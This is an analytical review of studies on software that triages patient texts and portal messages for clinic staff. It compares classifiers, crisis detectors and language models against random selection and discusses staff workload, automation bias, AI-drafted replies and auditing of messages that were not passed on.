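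The studies report different measures, but all of them can be compared with random selection. If staff read a random 40% of messages, they see about 40% of those that need staff. Software that sends staff 40% of messages is worth having only if it finds clearly more than 40% of those that need staff.

### Replies to heart-health texts

Lowres and colleagues trained software on 3,118 replies to two Australian heart programmes. Of these, 687 needed staff, including 383 health questions or concerns, 155 administrative requests and 107 requests to stop or pause the texts. Most of the others were general statements or thanks. Another 191 were blank and 74 contained only a positive emoticon, which software can easily leave alone.

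The researchers tested five kinds of classifier and an ensemble that combined their results. In each run, they trained the software on a random 70% of the replies and tested it on the other 935. They also tried adding keywords that would send a reply to staff. They reported errors as a share of all replies, so the table also gives misses as a share of the replies that needed staff.

| Software | Missed, as a share of all replies | Missed, as a share of replies needing staff | False alarms, as a share of all replies |
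|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13.44% | 61% | 1.87% |
| Neural network | 4.85% | 22% | 4.63% |
| Neural network with keywords | 3.19% | 14% | 7.71% |
| Naïve Bayes with keywords | 1.98% | 9% | 14.54% |
| Ensemble with keywords | 1.43% | 6.5% | 16.2% |

The ensemble's 1.43% means that the software missed about one in 15 of the replies that needed staff. That is still a good result. Out of 1,000 replies, staff would read 369 and find 207 of the 221 that needed them, whereas a random 369 would include only about 82 of those.

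Adding keywords to the neural network reduced the number of replies it missed by a third. For each extra reply it caught, staff had to read about two more that didn't need their attention, which most clinics would probably accept.

Some of the missed replies were polite or cheerful. One patient wrote that everything was excellent and then added, "You could probably take me of list". Another began "Just a query" and asked whether a daily walk was enough. Lowres and colleagues report that the software found all four replies that needed an answer within a day or two, and 106 of the 107 requests to stop or pause the texts. The one it missed read "no more texts now thanks", though the patient who asked to come off the list also seems to have wanted to stop. These counts cover the full set of replies. A test set would contain only about 32 of the 107 requests, so the software had probably been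 trained on some of the replies counted here.

The study is good evidence that software can spare staff from reading thank-you messages, but it can't show whether the same software would catch an urgent message, because none of the 3,118 replies was urgent.

### A detector for mental health crises

Swaminathan and colleagues looked for much more serious messages. They built Crisis Message Detector-1 (CMD-1) for Cerebral, an American online mental health care company that employed several of them. It flags messages that suggest suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. Staff still handled all the other messages in the usual way, so CMD-1 affected only how soon they saw a message.

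CMD-1 first checks whether a message contains any of 275 words or phrases, such as "hopelessness" or "feel terrible". If it does, a logistic regression adds up weights for the words and phrases in the message and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. CMD-1 sends messages that score above 0.01 to a team of crisis specialists.

To choose that threshold, the researchers asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid missing one crisis. The group settled on 20. For a calibrated score, the cost rule would give a threshold of 0.048. The researchers instead chose the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled messages, which they reported as 0.01.

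They tested CMD-1 twice, first on past messages and then in live use.

| | Past messages | Live use, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 102,471 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | about 0.5% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 12% | 97% |
| Positive predictive value | 35% | 66% |

The 99% sensitivity in the first test is much less impressive given that CMD-1 flagged about 440 of the 481 messages, or 91%. Staff who read that many messages at random would have found about 91% of the crises.

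The live results are far better. CMD-1 flagged roughly 780 messages during the month, about 25 a day, and two-thirds of them were crises. The 97% specificity seems to cover only the 9,795 messages that passed the keyword filter. Across all messages, specificity was about 99.7%.

Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the non-crisis messages in the first test, many of which came from patients who were about to have a crisis. This is plausible, but their check is puzzling. They randomly removed non-crisis messages from the live data until crises were as common as in the first test, and the AUC fell to 0.82. Removing non-crisis messages at random should barely change the AUC, because it doesn't depend on how common crises are.

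The scores don't quite fit the results either. In live use, the median score of non-crisis messages was 0.019, so at a threshold of 0.01 CMD-1 should have flagged more than half of them. That is incompatible with a specificity of 97%. Either the live system used a higher threshold, or the published scores come from a different version of the system or a different set of messages.

Calibration also changed between the tests. The researchers fitted a line to the log odds, as Platt scaling does. A calibrated score would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slope was 0.48 and the intercept 0.43 on past messages, compared with 0.96 and −1.43 in live use. By these lines, a score of 0.10 meant about a 35% chance of a crisis on past messages and about a 3% chance in live use. The team had retrained the model in between, but most of the change is what we would expect from the base-rate correction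 when crises fall from a third of messages to a few per cent.

### How many crises the detector missed

The error analysis covers 17 missed crises. The keyword filter screened out four of them because its list didn't include the phrases "ER", "tired of being alive", "not exist" and "not feeling okay". The regression scored the other 13 too low.

However, the paper's table of message characteristics lists 28 crises among the messages that the filter stopped, and Swaminathan and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The filter sensitivity they report, 99.3%, fits four missed crises. If there were 28, the filter's sensitivity would be 95%. The whole system would then have caught 516 of 557 crises, or 93%, instead of 516 of 533, or 97%. (The reported 97.5% matches 516 of the 529 crises that got past the filter.)

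The true number of missed crises may be higher. Crisis specialists labelled every message that CMD-1 flagged, but nobody systematically checked the rest. A missed crisis was counted only if staff noticed it and passed it to the specialists, as company policy required. If one in 1,000 of the 92,676 messages that the filter stopped was an unreported crisis, there would be another 93 misses, and sensitivity would fall to about 82%. Labelling a random sample of unflagged messages would have given a better estimate, though the sample would have to be large.

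CMD-1 got flagged messages to specialists quickly. The daily median time from a patient sending a message to a specialist triaging it ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. Most of that was spent waiting for the software, which checked for new messages every ten minutes, and the specialists typically took a minute or less. Before CMD-1, the average response time was more than nine hours, according to the company's internal analysis. A few messages that wait for days can make an average much longer than a median, and the older figure covers chat messages in general, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

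### Hazards in texts from Medicaid patients

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested 13 systems on 2,000 messages from patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio who were on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Several of the researchers work for Waymark, a company that provides care to Medicaid patients, though the results were unfavourable to the software.

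The researchers first removed messages that were only about appointments, bills or repeat prescriptions. Three doctors then read each remaining message, without seeing any system's answer, and judged whether it reported a hazard, such as a child's overdose or a problem in pregnancy. A majority vote decided most disagreements, and a senior doctor settled the rest. In total, 165 messages (8.25%) reported a hazard.

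Some of the systems learned from labelled messages. Three large language models were instead instructed to put safety first and escalate when in doubt. The table shows ten of the systems, and the other three were the same language models with added examples.

| System | Messages flagged | Hazards caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and pattern rules | 2.1% | 6% | 24% |
| Classifier for types of hazard | 3.1% | 7% | 18% |
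| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 91.3% | 97% | 9% |
| XGBoost on sentence vectors | 28.9% | 42% | 12% |
| Classifier that recommends an action | 21.7% | 42% | 16% |
| Controller, reward version | 91.4% | 93% | 8% |
| Controller, threshold version | 0.5% | 2% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 30% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.3% | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 2% | 23% |

The logistic regression caught 97% of hazards, but it flagged 91% of messages, so it did only slightly better than chance. Claude and GPT did about twice as well as chance, but each missed more than two-thirds of the hazards. They tended to miss the same ones, so together they caught 63 of the 165, only ten more than GPT alone.

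When the keyword rules flagged a message, they were right more often than most of the other systems, but they missed 155 hazards. A clinic that used them as its only safeguard would have sent staff 42 of the 2,000 messages.

The controller used reinforcement learning, with a penalty 25 times as large for a missed hazard as for a false alarm. Its two versions used the same scores, so they ranked messages equally poorly, with an AUC of 0.56. One version took whichever action had the highest expected reward and flagged nearly everything. The other used a threshold meant to give high sensitivity, but caught only four hazards. Evidently, a threshold can fail badly on new messages even when developers tuned it on messages from the same service.

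The best AUC was 0.61, for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. With an AUC that low, moving the threshold can't help much. The language models returned only a yes or no, so they had no threshold to move. Basu and colleagues also tried only one set of safety instructions, so it is unclear how many more hazards the models would have caught if asked, for example, to rate the danger from 0 to 10.

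### Scripted messages and real ones

The same language models looked much better on 41 messages that doctors had written for testing, 27 of which were hazards. They looked better still with retrieval-augmented generation, which here meant showing the model eight similar messages that doctors had already labelled.

| Model | Scripted hazards caught | With examples | Real hazards caught | With examples |
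|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 100% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 100% | 32.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 74.1% | 1.8% | 2.4% |

GPT-5.5 missed almost three-quarters of the hazards in real messages, and giving it examples made it slightly worse. A clinic that tested it only on the scripted messages would not have found this problem, because with examples it caught every hazard in them.

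Basu and colleagues suggest that the examples were less useful for real messages because these are full of slang, abbreviations and unstated context. Their measurements only partly support this. The real messages contained more colloquial language (59% versus 20% of the scripted ones) and were written at a lower reading level, but abbreviations and unstated context were more common in the scripted messages. Another possible reason is that doctors who invent a hazard tend to describe it clearly, with textbook symptoms, whereas a patient may not know which details matter.

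### Sending most messages to staff

Basu and colleagues decided beforehand that software could work without a doctor only if its sensitivity and specificity were both at least 80%. They took this standard from a trial of software that diagnoses eye disease. None of the 13 systems, 217 ensembles or 156 two-step combinations they tried met it. The best-balanced ensemble, which flagged a message if at least three of the 13 systems did, had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 57.5%.

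They also looked for ways to catch at least 80% of hazards, assuming a clinician reviewed every flagged message, and recommended two. One uses the logistic regression with a higher threshold than before. The other sends a message to staff if at least two of the 13 systems flag it.

| Policy | Sent to staff | Hazards caught | Expected from random selection | Hazards among unread messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
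| Logistic regression | 72.9% | 141 of 165 (85.5%) | 120 | 24 of 542 (4.4%) |
| At least two flags | 87.8% | 155 of 165 (93.9%) | 145 | 10 of 244 (4.1%) |

Basu and colleagues say this "did work" and compare it to cancer screening, in which a sensitive test comes before a more specific one. But most of the sensitivity comes from sending staff most of the messages. Compared with random selection, the logistic regression caught 21 more hazards and the two-flag policy caught only 10 more.

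The messages that nobody would read were about half as likely to be hazards as the average message, but that isn't safe enough by the developers' own standard. Given the 25-to-1 penalty used to train the controller, staff should read any message with more than a 3.8% chance of being a hazard. Under both policies, the unread messages averaged slightly above that. The two-flag policy's rate is based on only 10 hazards among 244 messages, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

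Two of the 13 systems accounted for most of the messages that the two-flag policy sent to staff. The logistic regression and the reward version of the controller each flagged 91% of messages. Both flagged about 1,680 of the 2,000, including 151 hazards, and two flags were enough to send a message to staff. The other 11 systems, including all the language models, added only about 76 messages and four hazards.

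The logistic regression's result is probably optimistic as well, because Basu and colleagues selected that policy using the test data. They tried every threshold for the individual systems, along with the ensembles and other combinations, on the 2,000 test messages. Of the 2,242 settings that caught at least 85% of hazards, they picked the one with the highest specificity. Their statement that they chose no thresholds on the test data can't be true of this policy. In a note to another analysis, they acknowledge that thresholds chosen on the test messages show only the best performance that tuning could achieve. They set the two-flag rule in advance, so it doesn't have this problem.

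The language models in this study are no longer the newest. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested the later GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but on 50 written vignettes. Results on scripted messages carried over badly to real ones, so a high score on vignettes wouldn't show that newer models have solved the problem. To find out, a clinic would have to test them on its own patients' messages.

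### Language models and portal messages

Language models have done much better on messages to an epilepsy clinic. Most of the models that Moura Junior and colleagues tested caught all 13 messages that five specialists unanimously called urgent. In a harder test, the researchers counted a message as urgent if at least three of the five specialists did.

| Model | Where it ran | Sensitivity | Specificity |
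|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Cloud | 98% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Cloud | 88% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Hospital's own computers | 82% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Cloud | 78% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hospital's own computers | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Hospital's own computers | 57% | 95% |

The published percentages imply that about 60 of the 503 messages were urgent by the majority standard. At least one specialist had disagreed about 47 of them, so the easier test left out more than three-quarters of the urgent messages. Moura Junior and colleagues conclude that such systems can safely rule out urgent messages "without missing a single true urgent case", but that holds only for the 13 on which all the specialists agreed. By the majority standard, GPT-4o missed seven urgent messages and GPT-OSS 20B missed 26.

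GPT-5 nonetheless caught 59 of the 60 urgent messages while flagging about 31% of all messages. Flagging the same share at random would have caught about 18 of the urgent ones.

The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. Yesil's (2026) summary, *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance*, interprets it as showing that models on a hospital's own computers can match those in the cloud. This matters to hospitals that don't want to send patients' messages to an outside company. Llama 4 Scout came close to GPT-4o, missing 11 urgent messages compared with seven, a difference that could be due to chance, but its sensitivity was well below GPT-5's.

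Basu and colleagues say the study closest to theirs is *Detecting emergencies in patient portal messages using large language models* (2025), by Liu, Wright and colleagues (not the team that built the flowchart chatbot). It also used retrieval, on messages to a single academic hospital. Basu and colleagues cite it as evidence that retrieval can help, but argue that their own patients wrote differently and reported different hazards.

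### Why the results differ so much

Results probably differ in large part because the studies tested different kinds of messages. Lowres and colleagues kept thank-you texts, and CMD-1's live test included everything patients sent, while Basu and colleagues removed routine administrative messages. Removing these makes software look worse, because they are easy to classify correctly.

If the Medicaid service had also received 2,000 texts that only said thanks, and the logistic regression had sent none of them to staff, it would have sent staff 36% of all messages instead of 73%. That is almost the same share as the Australian ensemble sent. The regression's specificity would have risen from 28% to 66%, but it would have missed the same 24 hazards. It would also have looked better against random selection, since a random 36% of messages would contain only 36% of the hazards. A clinic should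 therefore compare systems on the same messages, and look separately at those that describe symptoms.

Crisis messages are also easier to detect than general medical hazards. Many people in a crisis use words that rarely appear in other messages, so a list of phrases can find most of them. A hazard in a general medical service could be anything from chest pain to a baby who won't feed. Basu and colleagues had only 570 messages to train their classifiers on. If hazards were as common in those messages as in the test set, there were fewer than 50 examples to cover every type.

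An epilepsy clinic has an even narrower focus. Its doctors can agree in advance on what makes a message urgent, and the researchers also emphasized medical urgency in their instructions to the models. A doctor who reads messages from all kinds of Medicaid patients may call something a hazard for reasons that a short instruction doesn't cover.

The labels are another source of error. Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling*, trained software on 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis app used in and around Utah. Counsellors had labelled 15% of the conversations as higher risk. A neural network identified 62% of these, and a simpler model based on word frequencies identified 40%.

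Four reviewers then reread the conversations that the neural network had apparently got wrong. They sided with the software on 15 of the 32 it had supposedly missed. They also sided with it on some of its 33 false alarms, 13 according to the paper's table or about 20 according to its text. Busy counsellors may have forgotten to record a risk, or known something about the person from an earlier conversation. The reviewers didn't reread the conversations on which the software and the counsellor agreed, so the study can't give a corrected sensitivity. But it suggests that a clinic should have someone recheck the labels before blaming the software for every disagreement.

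Sensitivity also depends heavily on the threshold. The two SafeUT models ranked conversations about equally well, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88. The simpler model had lower sensitivity but raised fewer false alarms, and lowering its threshold would probably have closed much of the gap in sensitivity.

Accuracy targets can discourage designs that put timely help first. Southern California Permanente Medical Group uses software to prioritise portal messages for a central team of clinicians. According to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, the group's design made timely help a priority but lowered the software's scores on the usual measures.

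### Reading the most dangerous messages first

Software that can't safely decide which messages staff skip may still help decide which they read first. Basu and colleagues counted how many of the 13 systems flagged each message, which allows a rough test of this idea.

| Systems that flagged the message | Messages | Hazards | Share that were hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 13 | 120 | 30 | 25% |
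| 4 to 6 | 386 | 49 | 13% |
| 2 or 3 | 1,250 | 76 | 6% |
| 0 or 1 | 244 | 10 | 4% |

If staff read the messages with the most flags first, they would see 48% of the hazards in the first quarter of their reading, nearly twice as many as if they read in random order. They would still see the rest if they read every message.

A model trained to rank messages might do better than a count of flags. Gatto and colleagues also used their pairwise comparisons to sort whole inboxes. Two fairly small language models they trained for the task scored 15 and 16 points higher at sorting than models of the same size without that training.

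## What happens after a message reaches staff

A handoff protects a patient only if someone reads the message in time, understands it and can act on it. Studies of handoff rules usually count a dangerous message as caught once the software flags it, even if staff wouldn't read it until after the weekend.

### How long a message waits

Suppose one nurse reads all the handed-off messages at five minutes each, or 12 an hour. This pace is realistic. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that clinicians at Stanford took an average of 4.3 minutes to read and answer a message, and nurses took about eight.

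If messages arrive at random at a rate of λ an hour, and the nurse can handle μ an hour, queueing theory gives the average wait before the nurse opens a message:

wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

This assumes that most messages are quick to deal with and a few take much longer.

| Handoffs per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 55 minutes |

Going from 9 handoffs an hour to 11 increases the number of messages by 22% but makes the wait almost four times as long. At 12 an hour, the queue keeps growing. A clinic that lowers its hazard threshold to catch more dangerous messages could therefore delay all of them, unless it also adds staff or changes the order in which staff read messages.

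Suppose one of the 11 messages each hour is urgent, and the nurse always opens urgent messages first. Urgent messages then wait 5 minutes on average and the others wait 60. But this helps only the urgent messages that the software recognises. If it labels half the messages urgent, those wait about 8 minutes and the rest, including any emergencies it missed, wait about 100. A clinic can limit the longest waits by moving any message to the front once it has waited a set time. It can also send messages that suggest danger to a separate team, as Cerebral did. Its crisis specialists typically triaged CMD-1's flagged messages within 15 minutes.

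### Nights and weekends

A clinic that opens from 9 to 5 on weekdays has staff for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. A text that arrives at 5pm on Friday waits 64 hours. The University of Pennsylvania's check-in programme aimed to call patients back by the next business day, which is fine for a question about a prescription but too slow for a report of chest tightness.

The weekend backlog also delays replies the following week. If 60 messages are waiting on Monday morning and another 9 arrive each hour, a nurse who handles 12 an hour reduces the backlog by only 3 an hour. Clearing it takes 20 working hours, so it lasts until Wednesday afternoon even if nobody writes overnight. Two nurses working at that rate would clear it in four hours.

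At night, a clinic could send only the hazard flags to an on-call nurse and leave the rest until morning. False alarms are worse then because they may wake the nurse, but missed hazards are also worse because nobody will see the message for hours. The daytime threshold may therefore not be right at night.

An automatic reply is safer if it gives a time that staff can meet and tells the patient what to do in an emergency: "A nurse will read this after 9am on Monday. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, call an ambulance now." A reply such as "Thanks, we've passed your message to the team" could persuade someone with chest pain to wait for a response. The clinic should send the emergency advice with every out-of-hours reply, because the software may not have recognised the hazard.

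### Who has to answer

If five people share an inbox, each may assume that someone else is reading it. A clinic needs a named person on duty and a deputy, and the software can alert the deputy if nobody opens an urgent message within, say, 15 minutes. The message should stay in the queue until someone records what they did about it, because a nurse may open it and then get called away.

Without a triage team, the work can fall on doctors after hours. *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use* quotes a rheumatologist in Ontario who spent 30 to 45 minutes on messages at the end of every day. In Duke University's endocrinology division, nurses intercept all portal messages, which number in the hundreds each week. According to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, this protects the doctors but has shifted a substantial workload to the nurses.

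The staff member who reads the message also needs the right skills and the means to act. A clerk can move an appointment but may not realise that a swollen leg could mean a blood clot. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care doctors reviewed an AI system's consultations with actors playing patients. The doctors felt that the review system gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly.

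### A chemotherapy chatbot with staff watching

Penny is a texting chatbot that the University of Pennsylvania tested with patients who had gastrointestinal cancers. It reminds them to take capecitabine, a chemotherapy pill with complicated doses and schedules. It also asks about symptoms, gives advice on mild ones and passes severe ones to staff.

Siwicki reports in *Penn Medicine uses AI chatbot 'Penny' to improve cancer care* that Penny correctly interpreted about 93% of nearly 4,000 medication texts and 98% of more than 500 symptom texts. It therefore misread roughly 280 medication texts and 10 symptom texts. The study team watched every exchange in real time and acted on most of the errors straight away. The results are encouraging, but because of this monitoring, they don't show how safe Penny would be if staff saw only the messages it handed off.

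*An augmented intelligence mobile phone chatbot for medication adherence and toxicity management* (Lau-Min, Marini and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail about the first 20 patients. The team had aimed for no incorrect recommendations, but reviewers found 150 about medication and 9 about symptoms in 2,149 exchanges, or about eight per patient over about three months.

Penny misread the patient's message in eight of the nine symptom errors, but 87% of the medication errors happened because Penny's schedule or dose didn't match the prescription. A confidence score for the patient's text wouldn't catch these mismatches, since a reply of "TAKEN" is clear even if the reminder gave the wrong dose. The team's plan to connect Penny to the health record is a more promising fix.

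Patients responded to only about a quarter of the weekly check-ins at first, though Siwicki reports that this later rose to about 70%. In interviews, 12 of the first 20 patients said the reminders were reliable but the symptom tool was too simplistic to help. Constant monitoring would also be hard to scale, because at the same rate of exchanges per patient, 1,000 patients would produce about 107,000 in three months.

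### Fewer calls to Duke's triage nurses

Duke Cancer Institute is introducing an AI voice agent at all eight of its North Carolina locations. The agent collects information from callers and filters out non-clinical requests (Yesil, 2026, *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*). In a pilot, it cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*).

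Suppose 900 of every 1,000 calls used to go straight to a nurse and about 300 do now. We can't tell from the reduction how many of the other 600 callers needed a nurse. Some may have reached one later, in which case the nurses' workload fell by less than two-thirds.

The difficult calls are medical ones that sound administrative. For example, a patient may call to move a chemotherapy session because they have a fever, which can be an emergency during treatment. If 1% of the 600 diverted calls were like this, the agent would divert six such patients in every 1,000 calls. Nurses could measure this by listening to a random sample of the diverted calls and checking how long those patients waited for help.

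### What staff see when they open a message

The screen could show staff only the patient's text, or add the software's best guess, its score, or a note that the software was unsure. Experiments have shown that this choice can affect people's decisions, though simulations of handoff systems often assume that people will decide as they would have without the software.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to judge whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI model had deferred all 80 photographs to people because it was unsure, and its guess was right for half of them. The table shows how accuracy varied with what participants saw. The last two figures are estimates based on the published averages.

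| Information shown with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's guess | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its guess | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew the model had deferred. Showing people only the model's guess raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the guess was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when the guess was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model's correct guesses, so seeing those guesses could help them less.

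This is a problem for handoffs based on low confidence, because staff receive the messages on which the software's guess is least reliable. But the participants weren't experts, and the researchers doubt that the same pattern will hold for every task.

A deferral notice had a worse effect in a study of 259 hospital clinicians, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The clinicians chose treatments for written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination, and an AI model gave a separate prediction for each condition. For one group, the software hid the predictions it classified as unreliable and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the conditions with unreliable predictions, and nearly all of those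 predictions were wrong.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The unreliable prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. They had all ticked a box to confirm that a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have assumed it did, or focused on the conditions for which they could see a prediction.

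The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference, though it would probably have increased unneeded treatments too. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and only 2 points among those who had. But the study wasn't designed to compare these groups, which also differed in age and training.

The same thing could happen with a text that raises two issues. If the screen shows "Confirm, 0.98" and leaves the symptom field blank, a clerk may conclude that the software checked for symptoms and found none. Showing "Not checked for symptoms" in that field would be clearer.

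Explanations may help if staff form their own opinion first. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested this with 20 biomedical researchers who weren't spine specialists. Each read the 30 spinal scan reports that a language model was least certain about, and judged whether a disorder was present. If they disagreed with the model, they saw its main reasons for and against, its conclusion and a probability, and could then change their answer.

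All 20 participants became more accurate, and they were more likely to change their answer when the model was right. The study can't show how much the reasons helped, because participants also learned that the model's answer differed from theirs. A clinic could still use the same order and have the nurse judge how urgent a message is before seeing the software's assessment.

When a patient's reply to a reminder is unclear, staff probably need to see only the earlier text and the interpretations the software couldn't choose between. Showing hazard scores is riskier. With a threshold of 0.038, the software flags some messages that have only a 4% chance of being dangerous, and a busy nurse who sees "4%" may dismiss a message the clinic wanted someone to read.

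### Checking drafted replies

Some software passes staff a drafted reply along with the patient's message. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that in a 2024 study, 58% of GPT-4's drafts were acceptable without editing, but 7% were unsafe if left unedited. At that rate, staff who corrected nine in ten unsafe drafts would still send 7 unsafe replies per 1,000, and staff who corrected half would send 35. Newer models may write fewer unsafe drafts, but a clinic still needs to know what share of them its staff correct.

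Researchers can measure how much people defer to software by planting errors in its suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI suggestion attached. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists correctly rated 19.8% of the cases with wrong suggestions and 79.7% of the others. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

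The experiment gives reason to doubt that an expert reviewer will catch most mistakes. Checking a letter is different from checking a mammogram, though, and a nurse may find it easier to spot a wrong dose than a radiologist does to overrule a suggested rating. Labelling a draft as AI-written may not help reviewers catch mistakes. The same paper cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

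Studies of written replies are somewhat more encouraging. The doctors who oversaw the AI consultations consistently corrected details the system had made up. In 55% of cases, they saw no clinically significant reason to edit the system's message to the patient, close to the 58.3% for messages by other doctors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes software that checks drafts for errors. The drafts clinicians chose to use had an average of 0.27 flagged errors, 60% fewer than the comparison figure of 0.69. Clinicians therefore seem to avoid the worst drafts, though they still used some with flagged errors. Some of these flags were probably false alarms.

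The way staff edit drafts also matters. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited a model's draft directly for others, and told the model what to change for the rest. Giving instructions took less effort than direct editing but was less precise and introduced errors. Many of the edits adapted a generic answer to the hospital's own practices, which a model can't do well unless someone tells it what they are.

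### Whether drafts save time

Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies. In the five-week Stanford pilot in 2023, Garcia and colleagues found that 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts available to them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports almost the same rate, 19.4%, among 75 professionals in New York. Better instructions to the model raised that rate from 12% to 20%.

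Drafts didn't save time at Stanford. The average time to read a message and reply was 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians felt better, though. Their average task load score fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion dropped slightly. But fewer than half completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group.

Clinicians can lose time on drafts they don't use. In New York, the software wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody replied to. Researchers quoted by TechTarget estimate that reviewing a draft adds about 135% to the time spent on a message, although they couldn't tell how often clinicians read the drafts they didn't use. Heavy editing can also slow clinicians down. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Burdick says that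 drafts save doctors about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft is of substantial benefit only if doctors need to edit less than 30% of it.

Studies from autumn 2026 haven't changed these conclusions much. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) reports that drafts didn't reduce clinicians' after-hours work. The summary's headline reports faster replies, but its description reports an increase in turnaround time. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) found that clinicians expected to edit drafts from two hospital-managed models less than drafts from Epic, a large supplier of health records. That study used only 51 messages and didn't measure whether the better drafts saved time.

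*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a finding by Poursoltan and colleagues. Messages that interpreted clinical information took doctors the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time overall because they were so frequent. Scheduling is also the easiest topic for software to handle with a short list of intents. A clinic might therefore save more time by automating clear requests to confirm or rebook than by drafting replies for doctors to correct.

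### Auditing the messages staff never saw

Staff soon notice when the software hands off too many messages. But when it fails to pass on a message they needed to see, they find out only if the patient complains, writes again or falls ill. The clinic can check for such errors by having someone read a random sample of the messages the software didn't pass on.

If a share m of those messages needed staff, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

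1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

The table shows how many messages the clinic must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

| True miss rate among kept messages | Messages to read |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the miss rate is 1%, a sample of only 100 would contain no misses more than a third of the time. The 299 messages are also only enough to detect a problem. To estimate a miss rate of around 1% to within half a percentage point either way, the clinic needs

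n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005²

or about 1,520 messages. Clinicians in the Stanford study took about 32 seconds to deal with a message that they didn't reply to. At that speed, 299 messages would take 2 hours 40 minutes and 1,520 would take more than 13 hours.

The clinic can use the audit to estimate sensitivity. Suppose the software receives 10,000 messages in a month and hands off 3,000, of which 700 needed staff. An auditor reads 300 of the other 7,000 and finds four misses. At that rate, there would be about 93 misses among the 7,000, so the software's sensitivity is about 700/793, or 88%. Because this estimate is based on only four misses, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 75% to 97%. If the auditor read 1,500 messages and found 20 misses, the range would narrow to about 83% to 92%.

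Checking a larger share of the messages that were almost handed off finds more misses, but it barely improves the estimate of the total. Suppose 1,000 of the 7,000 are close calls with a miss rate of 5%, and the other 6,000 have a rate of 0.7%. A random sample of 300 would contain about four misses, while 150 from each group would contain eight or nine. The additional misses give developers more examples to learn from, but most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the 6,000 messages with higher confidence scores. The clinic also has to scale up each group separately when calculating the total.

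Auditors make mistakes too, especially if they expect nearly every message to be harmless. If they recognise only 80% of misses, they need to read 373 messages instead of 299 to have the same chance of finding one. The clinic could mix the sampled messages into the ordinary queue without marking them, so that staff read them as carefully as the rest.

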